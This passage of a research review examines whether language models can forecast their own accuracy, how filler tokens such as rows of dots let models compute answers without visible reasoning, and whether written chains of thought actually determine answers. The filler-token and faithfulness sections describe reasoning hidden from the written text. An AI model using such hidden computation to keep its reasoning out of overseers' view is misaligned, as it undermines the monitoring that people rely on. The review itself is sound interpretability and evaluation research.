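Comparing a model's results with people's can also separate the explanations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained one set of probes to predict those ratings and another to predict how often the model would solve each problem. Both sets read the model's activations before it wrote anything. The table shows how well the predictions for GPT-OSS-20B ranked the problems, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

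| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty for students, from activations** | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **Model's own success, from activations** | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Model's own success, from the words in the problem** | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The activations predict which questions students find hard much better than which questions the model will get right. The scores in the second row also fall as the model reasons for longer, as expected if a model can't simulate a long chain of thought in advance. But the scores in the third row, which uses no activations, fall by an even larger proportion. Some of the decline is probably due to the measurement, because the model fails less often with more reasoning, which leaves fewer differences to predict, and the researchers estimated each success rate from only five attempts.

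Predictions of the model's own success identified its failures better than the student ratings did. This shows that the activations hold information beyond how hard people find a problem. It doesn't show privileged access to the model's own limits, because other language models may fail on the same problems. The best probe scores in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) were 0.88 on competition problems rated from people's results and 0.58 on school problems rated from language models' attempts. The two sets contain different problems, so the type of rating may not be the only cause of the gap.

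Many successful probes have not been compared with a strong predictor outside the model. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Masdemont and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations after it had read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, this worked well for factual questions but less well for school mathematics. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimated how much of the success of such predictions comes from features of the question alone. After controlling for those features, it found that the model's awareness of its own state contributed much less than earlier work had reported.

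### Ten models trained to forecast their accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) give the most detailed account of what a forecast tracks. They tested ten small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered with the letter of an option as the next token, so the experiment measures what they can do in a single forward pass. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option, so they didn't need to sample answers.

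Before training, each model read a question and its options and stated its percentage chance of being right. These forecasts were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.04 on average). The researchers then added a probe after the last layer and a small set of trainable parameters throughout the model, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. On topics left out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73.

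That comparison changes two things at once, since the earlier forecasts were in words and the later ones came from a probe. The training also left the adapted network unable to answer questions, so the forecasts come from a modified copy of the model that answers the questions.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the trained forecasts followed accuracy or output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are, whether or not they are right. They define it as

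output consistency = 1 - H / log(M),

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, -(the sum of p × log p over the options). If the model spreads its probability evenly, the consistency is 0. If it puts everything on one option, the consistency is 1.

Suppose a model gives 97% probability to option B and 1% to each of three others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if B is right and 0.01 if C is right, but its consistency is about 0.88 in both cases. A forecaster that uses only consistency will therefore give the same forecast for a reliable success and a reliable error.

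For Qwen3.5-9B, the forecasts behaved differently on medicine and arithmetic:

| Correlation of trained forecasts with | Medical questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| **Output consistency** | 0.94 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the forecasts were close to the truth when the model reliably chose the right option and much too high when it reliably chose a wrong one. They never fell below 25%, the score of a random guess among four options, although the model's chance of choosing the right option was often far lower. On arithmetic, however, the forecasts did identify confident errors.

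The researchers attribute the difference to how closely the test resembled the training. The medical test covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions, while the training covered other specialties. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training included harder multiplication, as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers. When models trained on arithmetic forecast their results in science and medicine, their forecasts tracked consistency instead of accuracy. Across individual questions, too, forecasts tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

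Forecasts of consistency transfer to new questions because a model can estimate its consistency from the spread of its probabilities on any question, but it can't determine whether an answer is true in the same way. If its training text repeated a false claim often enough, the model may give the wrong option as high a probability as it would give a right one, and the spread won't distinguish the two cases. If such a forecast were used to decide when to reason, the model would skip the chain of thought on these errors.

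Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency first-person self-knowledge. They call tracking accuracy third-person, since an observer could also learn from examples which topics a model is good at. The models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. In a second experiment, the probe read the middle of the network instead of the end. Its forecasts still followed consistency, so the signal doesn't simply come from the output probabilities, but most of the special ability to follow accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

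However, a record of results by topic doesn't fully explain the arithmetic result, because all the test questions belonged to one category and a correlation of 0.99 requires telling them apart. The forecaster may have relied partly on larger numbers being harder. Training on 108,000 arithmetic questions may also have taught the adapted network to work out the right option, which it could then compare with the original model's preference. This would fit the weaker result from the middle layers, where the calculation might be unfinished. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the forecaster caught the errors because it had become better at arithmetic than the model it was judging.

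They also did not have one model forecast another's accuracy. Consistency is a property of the model's own answers, which makes it a good candidate for privileged access. But if models tend to give inconsistent answers to the same questions, another model could estimate this model's consistency from its own.

### Forecasts when failure is costly

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested what models say about their abilities without special training and how they act on it, rather than what information researchers can extract with trained probes. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve a task before giving its forecast.

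Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at ranking the tasks they would solve above the ones they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less accurately than several models from the other two families.

In the next experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. It could decline a contract or accept it and earn $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If p is the chance of success, accepting earns on average

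p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1 dollars,

so a model that cares only about average profit should accept when p is above 0.5.

Overconfidence can lead to bad decisions here even when the model ranks tasks well. Suppose a model gives 90% to every task it will solve and 70% to every task it will fail. It accepts every contract and makes no profit on average. If it learned from its failures to lower each forecast by 30 percentage points, it would accept only the tasks it could solve and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

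Some models made a change like this. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose, although it ranked the tasks no better than before. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model remained overconfident, even though its recent experience was of tasks it could solve only half the time. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the poor results came mainly from the forecasts.

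The third experiment tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model fixes problems in real software over many steps. After each tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and in some cases did worse.

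Poor calibration counts against the idea that these models report an accurate internal estimate of their chance of success. They may still have that information but give forecasts that are too high. Their ability to rank tasks doesn't show privileged access to their own limits, because a model could rank programming tasks by how hard they look to programmers. Barkan and colleagues didn't test whether another model could make the same forecasts.

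### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Asking models about something other than confidence may also be more useful. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to their goals. Effort and ability ratings usually predicted failure as well as or better than confidence ratings did, and effort ratings were less over-optimistic. The emotional ratings were of little use.

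On the harder tasks, each model's best rating improved discrimination over confidence by an average of 6.7 points for commercial models and 8.9 for open ones. These averages somewhat overstate the gain, since the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Effort was the best predictor of failure on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were the best on recall tasks.

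An effort rating is closer than a confidence rating to what a model needs to know when deciding whether to reason. A question may be hard because the model lacks a fact, which more reasoning won't supply, or because it takes many steps, in which case writing them out can help. But in the main experiments, the models rated effort after answering, when a long solution in the conversation would itself suggest high effort. The researchers also report that ratings made before the attempt helped decide which tasks to trust a model with. They take no position on whether any of the ratings reflect privileged access.

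### Long multiplication and an ambiguous forecast

In an informal experiment posted to a web forum, an independent researcher found the opposite error: models underestimated their own ability. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve multiplication problems, with numbers ranging from three to fourteen digits. It estimated less than a 0.5% chance of solving those with eight or more digits and gave up on them. When the prompt required it to attempt every problem and check each answer by a second method, it got all twelve right, though it still estimated less than a 1% chance for the hardest. He reports similar underconfidence in GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

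One person did this work. He ran each condition four times and discarded the most unusual run. The forum's automatic filter rejected his write-up for relying too heavily on AI-generated text. He used the companies' public chat websites and couldn't rule out that GPT and Gemini ran code. The successful prompts also differed from the original in several ways, so the results can't show which instruction made them succeed.

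The result would be hard to interpret even if others repeated it, because the prompt was for the chance of "solving" the problem and didn't specify whether Claude would answer directly or work through the steps. A forecast below 1% may be accurate for a direct answer to a fourteen-digit multiplication, but it is much too low for an attempt that works through the partial products and checks them. For nine-digit numbers, Claude's forecast was 0.1% when the prompt was only for a forecast, and 15 to 25% when the prompt was also for a solution. The difference might reflect an unstable estimate of one probability or estimates of two different probabilities.

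### Two forecasts for one question

Most of the other studies specify whether the model reasons before answering, but test only one of the two conditions. Yax and colleagues had models forecast their performance when answering directly, and Barkan and colleagues had them forecast their performance when writing programs without hidden reasoning. Afzal and colleagues used probes to predict success with a chain of thought. Without forecasts for both conditions, these studies can't show whether a model can predict how much reasoning would help.

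Suppose a model accurately forecasts a 30% chance of getting each of two questions right when it answers directly. With a chain of thought, its chance is 90% on one and 35% on the other. The direct forecasts are identical, but the gains from reasoning are 60 and 5 percentage points. A second forecast, of its chance of being right after reasoning, would distinguish the two questions.

The difference between a model's forecasts of its success with and without reasoning would also be a harder test of self-knowledge than either forecast alone. Both kinds of success generally fall as questions get harder, so a model can forecast either one fairly well by ranking questions from easy to hard. The gain from reasoning doesn't follow that ranking, since it is near zero for both the easiest and the hardest questions. To forecast the gain, a model has to judge where a question falls relative to two of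 its own limits, one for direct answers and one for answers after reasoning, and these limits differ between models.

The closest experiment to this is Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkSwitcher*. They sampled a reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems in a brief and a long mode and recorded the success rate in each. They then trained a small network to predict both rates from the model's internal representation of the problem. The software chooses the long mode when

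predicted success with long reasoning - predicted success with brief reasoning ≥ a threshold.

Training penalised errors in the predicted difference as well as in the two rates. The table shows averages over seven sets of problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One comparison uses a newer version of BERT (Afzal and colleagues' baseline) trained to choose the mode from the text.

| How the mode was chosen | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
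|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 46.0% | 1,079 |
| Always long | 64.6% | 7,617 |
| Long 75% of the time, at random | 58.9% | 5,918 |
| BERT | 60.7% | 6,021 |
| Predicted difference | 62.8% | 5,405 |

Choosing a mode by the predicted difference gave higher accuracy than using BERT, with fewer tokens. Much of its advantage over random choice could come from recognising which dataset a problem belongs to. Within MATH-500, it scored 91.3%, while choosing the long mode at random 90% of the time scored 90.4% with almost the same number of tokens. BERT is also a weak outside predictor to compare against, because it is far smaller than the model it predicts. The experiment doesn't test direct answers, since the brief mode still wrote out steps. The model also never stated either forecast.

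*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the confidence a model stated with and without a chain of thought when predicting world events. The model's confidence was almost the same either way. This was close to correct, because reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in its training. The same result would be a clear failure on long multiplication, where reasoning improves accuracy much more.

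No published study appears to have asked a model for both forecasts and compared their difference with the measured gain. A fairly simple experiment could do this. Before answering each question, the model would state its probability of being correct if its answer had to begin with the first token, and its probability if it could first write as many steps as it liked. It would give the two forecasts in separate conversations, so that it couldn't adjust one to fit the other, and without written working, so that it couldn't solve the problem first. Researchers would then run each question many times in each mode. With 50 attempts per mode, the measured gain on a question would have a standard error of up to 0.1, so they would need many questions or more attempts.

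The questions should vary in gain within each type. A set that mixed capital cities with long multiplication would reward a model for recognising arithmetic. The model would have to do more than recognise the type of question if the set contained equally long questions like the one about Haryana, only some of which it could answer directly. The score should measure how well forecast gains agree with measured gains within each type. Overconfidence would matter less than it did for Barkan and colleagues' contracts, because a model that overestimates both probabilities by 20 points still gets their difference right.

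A second model of similar ability would make the same two forecasts about the first, after both had trained on the same record of the first model's results. The researchers would then reverse the roles and focus on questions where the two models' gains from reasoning differ. If the outside model predicted the results on those questions as well as the model forecasting itself, the forecasts would give no evidence of privileged access. If each model was better than the other at predicting its own direct answers but not its answers after reasoning, that would fit self-simulation, in which a model can simulate a short answer but not a long chain of thought. If each model was better at predicting its own gain, that would be the best evidence that a model knows when it needs to write out its steps.

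## Whether filler tokens move the limit, and whether models know it

Putting meaningless tokens between a question and the answer can change a model's chance of getting the question right without reasoning. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations, and it solved 31% when it answered at once but 61% when filler tokens came first. The filler was a row of dots or a count from one upwards, so it contained no information about the problem. A forecast for a direct answer assumes a fixed chance of success, so it leaves out this effect. To know what it can answer directly, a model would also have to know how filler changes its chances.

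### How a row of dots can help

Adding ten dots after a question gives the model ten more positions at which to compute, and attention lets each of them use the question. Suppose the model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Without filler, it has to recall 74 and 6 and add them within the last few positions. With filler, it could recall one number at an early dot and the other at a later dot, then read both and add them at the answer position, and none of this work would show in the text.

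Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can't use dots placed before the question to process it. In experiments, placing dots there has given little or no benefit.

Filler tokens, such as dots, can help a model with work that splits into independent parts, but they don't let it carry out a chain of dependent steps longer than its layers allow. At layer 20, a dot's position can use what earlier positions computed in the first 19 layers, but not what they compute in layer 40. Written steps can carry a result back to the first layer, but dots can't because they are the same whatever the model has computed.

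### Early failures and a trained success

Filler tokens didn't seem to help in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Lanham, Chen and colleagues replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning with rows of "..." tokens, some as long as the longest chain the model had written for that question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests and fell slightly on some. However, real reasoning had raised the score by more than five points on only one of the eight, the algebra set AQuA, so filler had little gain to match on the other seven.

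An informal experiment the same year also found no benefit in GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, but GPT-4 scored about ten points higher on GSM8K's school maths problems when it wrote out filler first. The researcher had no explanation for the improvement.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that the transformer design doesn't prevent models from using filler tokens. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model reads a list of short groups of digits and decides whether any three groups add up to a multiple of 10 in every place. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three groups add up to 10 in both places.

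Dots are useful here because a list of 12 groups contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs. In one layer, the model can add a different pair at each dot. In the next, it can search the list at each dot for a third group that cancels the sum. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. This method needs few layers but many positions.

When the lists had six groups, the model learned the puzzle with or without dots. With 12 groups, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without them, which was close to guessing, even though the version without dots trained five times as long. To test whether the model was using the dots for computation, the researchers froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original dots.

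In the other puzzle, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts pairs of groups that add up to zero, but a code disguises the digits and only the last input token identifies the code. The model therefore processes all the groups before it receives the code, and it can't revise that earlier computation. The filler repeated the groups after the code, so the model could decode them at the new positions. The best of five runs scored 94% with filler, 79% without it and 95% with a written chain. The same reasoning suggests why it might help to repeat a question that comes at the end of a long document.

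Pfau and colleagues got these results only with special training. For 3SUM, half of the training examples contained written chains that listed the sums of all the pairs in a fixed order. No sum depended on another, so the model could learn to do the same additions while processing the dots. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14 groups. When later steps in the chains depended on earlier results, the models failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs. People's written reasoning usually has such steps, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

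In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) applied the logit lens to a model of the same size trained on 3SUM. In the first two layers, the activations at the dots resembled numbers from the missing chain of thought. By the last layer, the model's top prediction was a dot, and the number often ranked second. His lists had seven groups, only slightly longer than the lists Pfau and colleagues' model could solve without dots, so his model may not have needed the computation at the dots.

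### What no amount of filler can do

A transformer with filler tokens can still solve only problems in TC0, the class of highly parallel problems that also limits what it can solve when it answers directly. If the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the input length, a circuit that simulates the transformer still has a polynomial number of gates, and its depth doesn't change.

Pfau and colleagues left open whether filler lets a transformer solve every problem in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that it does, for a slightly idealised form of attention. Their proof expresses each problem as a logical formula about positions in the input. If the formula has k variables and the input has n tokens, n^k filler tokens give each assignment of values to the variables its own position. The transformer then evaluates the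 formula from the inside out, using one layer per level of nesting. With three variables and an input of 50 tokens, this takes 125,000 filler tokens, so we can learn little from the proof about what a real model can do with 25 dots.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that filler tokens can increase what a transformer can compute. With limited numerical precision, the transformers it studies can compute only some of the functions in AC0, a class defined like TC0 but without majority gates. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens lets them compute all of these functions. In an experiment, two-layer transformers with filler learned to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, while those without it seemed unable to learn this. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that results of this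 kind hold for several types of attention and model widths, as long as the model has enough memory at each position to tell the positions apart.

If TC0 is smaller than P, as most complexity theorists believe, some problems need written steps no matter how many filler tokens a model gets. A model that knew its limits would have to distinguish these problems from those it could solve with filler tokens alone.

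### Gains without special training

Large models eventually began to benefit from filler without being trained to use it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without a count such as "1 2 3" after the problem. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, a count to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, a count to 100 raised it from 47% to 59%. Repeating the problem several times worked about equally well for this model and was more reliable for weaker ones. The oldest model to show a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

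The prompt had described the filler as extra space to process the problem, and that description might have encouraged the model to give better answers. He therefore varied the description in a follow-up test on the competition problems:

| What Opus 4.5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no description | 50.4% |
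| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The description of extra space, but no filler | 45.8% |

The gain came from the tokens themselves, whatever the prompt said about them.

Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in open-weight models, whose activations they could examine. They used the equations, questions like the one about Haryana, and two kinds of addition. One kind adds a given number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and the other adds two atomic numbers. The table shows how much the models' accuracy rose with filler.

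| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| **One fact plus a number** | 54% to 72% | not tested |
| **Sum of two facts** | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| **Letter of a name** | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| **System of equations** | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

Kimi K2 received slightly easier equations because it solved too few of the originals. For the additions with one fact, the researchers kept only facts that the model could usually recall when asked for them alone, so most of its errors there probably came from combining the steps. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but the same numbers or letters in scrambled order gave smaller gains. Very long filler helped less. Qwen3 480B improved slightly on the letter questions but not on addition.

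On sums of two facts, filler changed more answers than the small net gain reflects. With counting filler, DeepSeek V3 corrected 135 of its 1,500 answers (9%), but it also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without filler. A model couldn't predict from the average gain alone which of its own answers filler would fix.

Surprisingly, the largest gain came on the equations, where each value depends on the one before. One example sets bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec - 21, then asks for 2 × cad - 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, in that order. Filler adds no layers for these steps, so DeepSeek V3 must already have had enough depth for the equations it solved only with filler, and something else must have stopped it from solving them without it. Perhaps it needed more room to keep the values apart, since each problem also defined variables irrelevant to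 the answer. Brauer and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### What the model computes at the dots

The researchers used three methods to find out what DeepSeek V3 does at the filler positions, starting with measuring attention. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, this share fell to 3 or 4% at the same layer, while the filler received 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another, so information from the question seemed to reach the answer partly through the dots.

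They then used the logit lens to read the activations. On sums of two facts, the first atomic number appeared most strongly at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, which suggests that the model recalled the facts but failed to add them. In some errors on questions about capitals, the city itself was harder to find in the activations, so the model may not have recalled it at all.

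To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers replaced the stored activations at the dots with those from another problem. Suppose the model is asked for the age at which Mozart died plus 93, which is 128. The replacement activations come from the same problem about Elizabeth I, for which the answer is 162. If the model uses what it computed at the dots, the swap should make 162 a more likely answer.

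Across 500 pairs of this kind, the transplant moved the model toward the other problem's answer. With 100 dots, that answer rose from about 96th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens to about 11th, and the model gave it 13% of the time. On the equations, the other problem's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th, but the model gave it only 6% of the time. The model changed its own answer in 35% of cases, so when the transplant changed the answer, it usually disrupted the calculation without fully replacing the result.

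A more precise version of this test used sums of two facts. Moving activations at only the 12 filler positions where the first atomic number was legible had 93% of the effect of moving them at all the filler positions. Moving activations at the other 41 had little effect. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 stores particular values at particular dots and then uses them.

Brauer and colleagues also included filler when they visually compared direct answers with written reasoning on the equations. With 25 dots, the values appeared across the filler positions in the same order of layers as in a direct answer. The hidden computation therefore looked more like a single pass spread over many positions than like written reasoning without the words, as we would expect from the theory.

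The researchers could also recover the hidden values without knowing the problem. They collected the tokens that the activations at the dots most resembled, removed those common to all problems, and gave the 50 strongest to other language models, which guessed the hidden values. When DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 had answered correctly, the best of these judges named the hidden values in its first two guesses 82 to 94% of the time. On sums of two facts, it relied partly on fragments of element names in the list. On the equations, where it had no such clues, it did no better than taking the top two numbers in the list, which included the hidden value 82% of the time.

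The intermediate values in these tasks all fit in a word or a number. The method may not work for hidden reasoning with steps that don't. The model itself might also be unable to report any of these values.

### The same filler in thirteen models

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table covers the ten models the researchers could prevent from writing out their reasoning.

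| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% to 61.7% | 96.0% to 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% to 57.0% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% to 32.7% | 70.6% to 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% to 40.2% | 61.0% to 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% to 22.8% | 92.0% to 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% to 16.0% | 99.3% to 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% to 14.1% | 77.0% to 82.7% |
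| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% to 12.6% | 31.5% to 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% to 13.4% | 42.2% to 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% to 9.7% | 69.6% to 69.2% |

Most of these scores have a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points, so changes of two or three points may be noise. Only the Claude models and Gemini clearly gained on arithmetic, while several others gained only on multiplication.

Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is misleading. The researchers discarded about 90% of its attempts because it wrote out its reasoning, and the remaining problems were probably easier. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve because it scored above 98% on both tasks without filler.

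The kind of filler also matters. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animals and US states. On multiplication, the kinds that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no worked examples helped it most when the prompt had five or ten. A list of animals cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. Without filler, that model had scored 99.3% on the same problems when the researchers used an outside provider instead of running it themselves. The way a company runs a model can therefore change how many questions it appears able to answer directly.

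### Filler that can't see the question

Baherwani and colleagues also found a gain that hidden reasoning can't explain. They blocked attention from the filler positions in Qwen3-235B to everything before them, including the question. This made the activations at those positions the same for every problem, so the model couldn't have worked on the problem there. In a multiplication test without worked examples, filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% without the block and to 60.7% with it.

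The filler must have changed how the model processed the question at the answer position itself. It might have affected how the model divides its attention there, or helped simply by moving the answer further from the question. The researchers mention both possibilities but don't settle on one.

Another experiment, on counting the variables in a piece of code, compared a list of animals, which helped Qwen3-235B a lot, with Fibonacci numbers, which helped little. Copying activations from the animal filler into a run with the Fibonacci filler recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy at every tested layer up to layer 30, but none from layer 70 onwards. The choice of filler therefore has its effect early in the model. This doesn't show that the early layers contain the steps of a calculation, because the animals might only influence what the model does later.

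These results don't contradict the transplants, which involved other models and tasks, but they mean that a gain from filler isn't enough to show that a model is reasoning at the dots. Applying the same block to DeepSeek V3 on the equations could show how much of its 30-point gain depends on work at the filler positions.

### What a model would have to know about filler

Filler tokens are another reason a model can't find its limit by comparing the number of steps in a question with the number of layers it has. To predict its accuracy, the model would also need to know how many tokens follow the question, what kind they are, and whether the prompt includes worked examples.

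General knowledge about filler wouldn't be enough either, because a model that had read that filler helps would be right about some cases and badly wrong about others. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, a count to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, while ten repeats of the problem raised it to 68%. Yet Brauer and colleagues cite a later result of his in which a count to 300 raised the same model's accuracy on three-step factual questions from 18% to 34%. DeepSeek V3 showed no significant gain on his arithmetic problems.

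This also complicates tests of forecasts. A forecast of 31% for DeepSeek V3's equations would be accurate without filler and 30 points too low with it, so researchers have to specify the format before scoring the forecast. The request for a forecast usually comes after the question and adds tokens. A model could use those tokens to work on the question and base its forecast on an answer it wouldn't reach if it had to reply immediately. Researchers could control for this by putting the same number of tokens before the answer as before the forecast.

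Models can benefit from filler without knowing anything about it. Opus 4.5 gained just as much from filler tokens when the prompt called them distractors, and Baherwani and colleagues found that removing the hint about filler made almost no difference. Greenblatt described his results as very basic "meta-cognition", meaning that a model can to some extent decide what to work on internally. He later wrote that he should probably have chosen another word.

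A stricter test is to have models produce the filler themselves. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5 examples with filler before the answer and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler correctly in 927 of 1,300 attempts (71%). In those attempts, it solved 39.2% of the equations with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25, compared with 28.7% without filler. These gains are somewhat overstated if it followed the format more often on easy problems, but they are similar to its gains when the researchers supplied the filler.

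So the model can produce filler on request and benefit from it. But the examples had shown it what to write and how much, so it didn't need to recognise that the equations required more computation. In 21% of the attempts it skipped the dots and answered at once. Skipping them mainly on problems it could solve without them would be some evidence of a useful choice. Brauer and colleagues report how often it skipped them, but not on which problems.

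When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude models to write filler, Opus 4.5 ignored the instruction in 61% of its arithmetic attempts and reasoned in words instead. It got 67% of the remaining attempts right, compared with 57% when the researchers supplied the filler for every problem and blocked written reasoning. The model seems to have used filler more often on problems it could solve that way, and written steps more often on harder ones. This resembles good judgment about when to reason, but the problems varied in length, so the model might only have been responding to how long each one looked.

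Training hasn't yet taught models to write useful filler. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on multiplication, let it choose its own filler, and rewarded only right answers. Within about 30 steps it settled on the NATO alphabet ("alpha, bravo, charlie"), colours and fruits. But in tests after training, the NATO alphabet lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. In a test of 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

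Fine-tuning the model on filler sequences written by Opus 4.5 taught it to produce the same sequences but didn't improve its answers. Opus's useful computation happens in its activations, so another model can't learn it by copying the filler. A written chain of thought is easier to teach because the text contains the steps.

No published study appears to have asked models to predict how much filler would help them, or checked whether they write it unprompted. Researchers could test predictions with the same kind of paired forecasts as for the reasoning gain, using 50 dots instead of written steps. To test unprompted use, they could forbid reasoning in words, allow 50 tokens before the answer and not mention filler. Chatbots often restate a question out of habit, and repeating a question can work as filler, so restatement would be evidence of self-knowledge only if the model did it more often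 on the questions where it improved the answer.

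## Whether the visible reasoning does the work, and whether models treat it as if it did

If a model can work on a problem while writing a row of dots, it can also do so while writing sentences that contribute nothing. The answer might then come from computation in the layers that doesn't depend on the written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one can't settle whether this happens, because the model wrote it after giving its answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can read and use its steps, but it might not.

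Whether a model treats its visible steps as necessary is a separate question from whether its answer depends on them. A model that treats them as necessary should write them before answering and keep writing them when a user tries to hurry it. It could do this even on a question where the steps make no difference, or it could depend on the steps and still drop them as soon as someone asks for a quick reply.

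### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues, who found no benefit from filler in a 2023 experiment, also devised two tests of whether written reasoning influences the answer. In one, they cut off the chain of thought after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer is the same however early they cut, the later sentences didn't determine it. In the other, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued reasoning from there.

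In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population owns at least four. When a sentence in the model's reasoning was altered to give 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It used the altered figure even though the question still contained the correct one.

The table shows five of the eight sets of questions. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted the mistake.

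| | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AQuA (algebra)** | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| **LogiQA (logic)** | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| **MMLU (57 subjects)** | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| **HellaSwag (completing a text)** | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| **ARC-Easy (school science)** | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Reasoning influenced the answers most on algebra, where it also improved accuracy most. On LogiQA, cutting the chain of thought changed about a quarter of the answers, although reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. Written steps can therefore change a model's answers without making them much more likely to be right.

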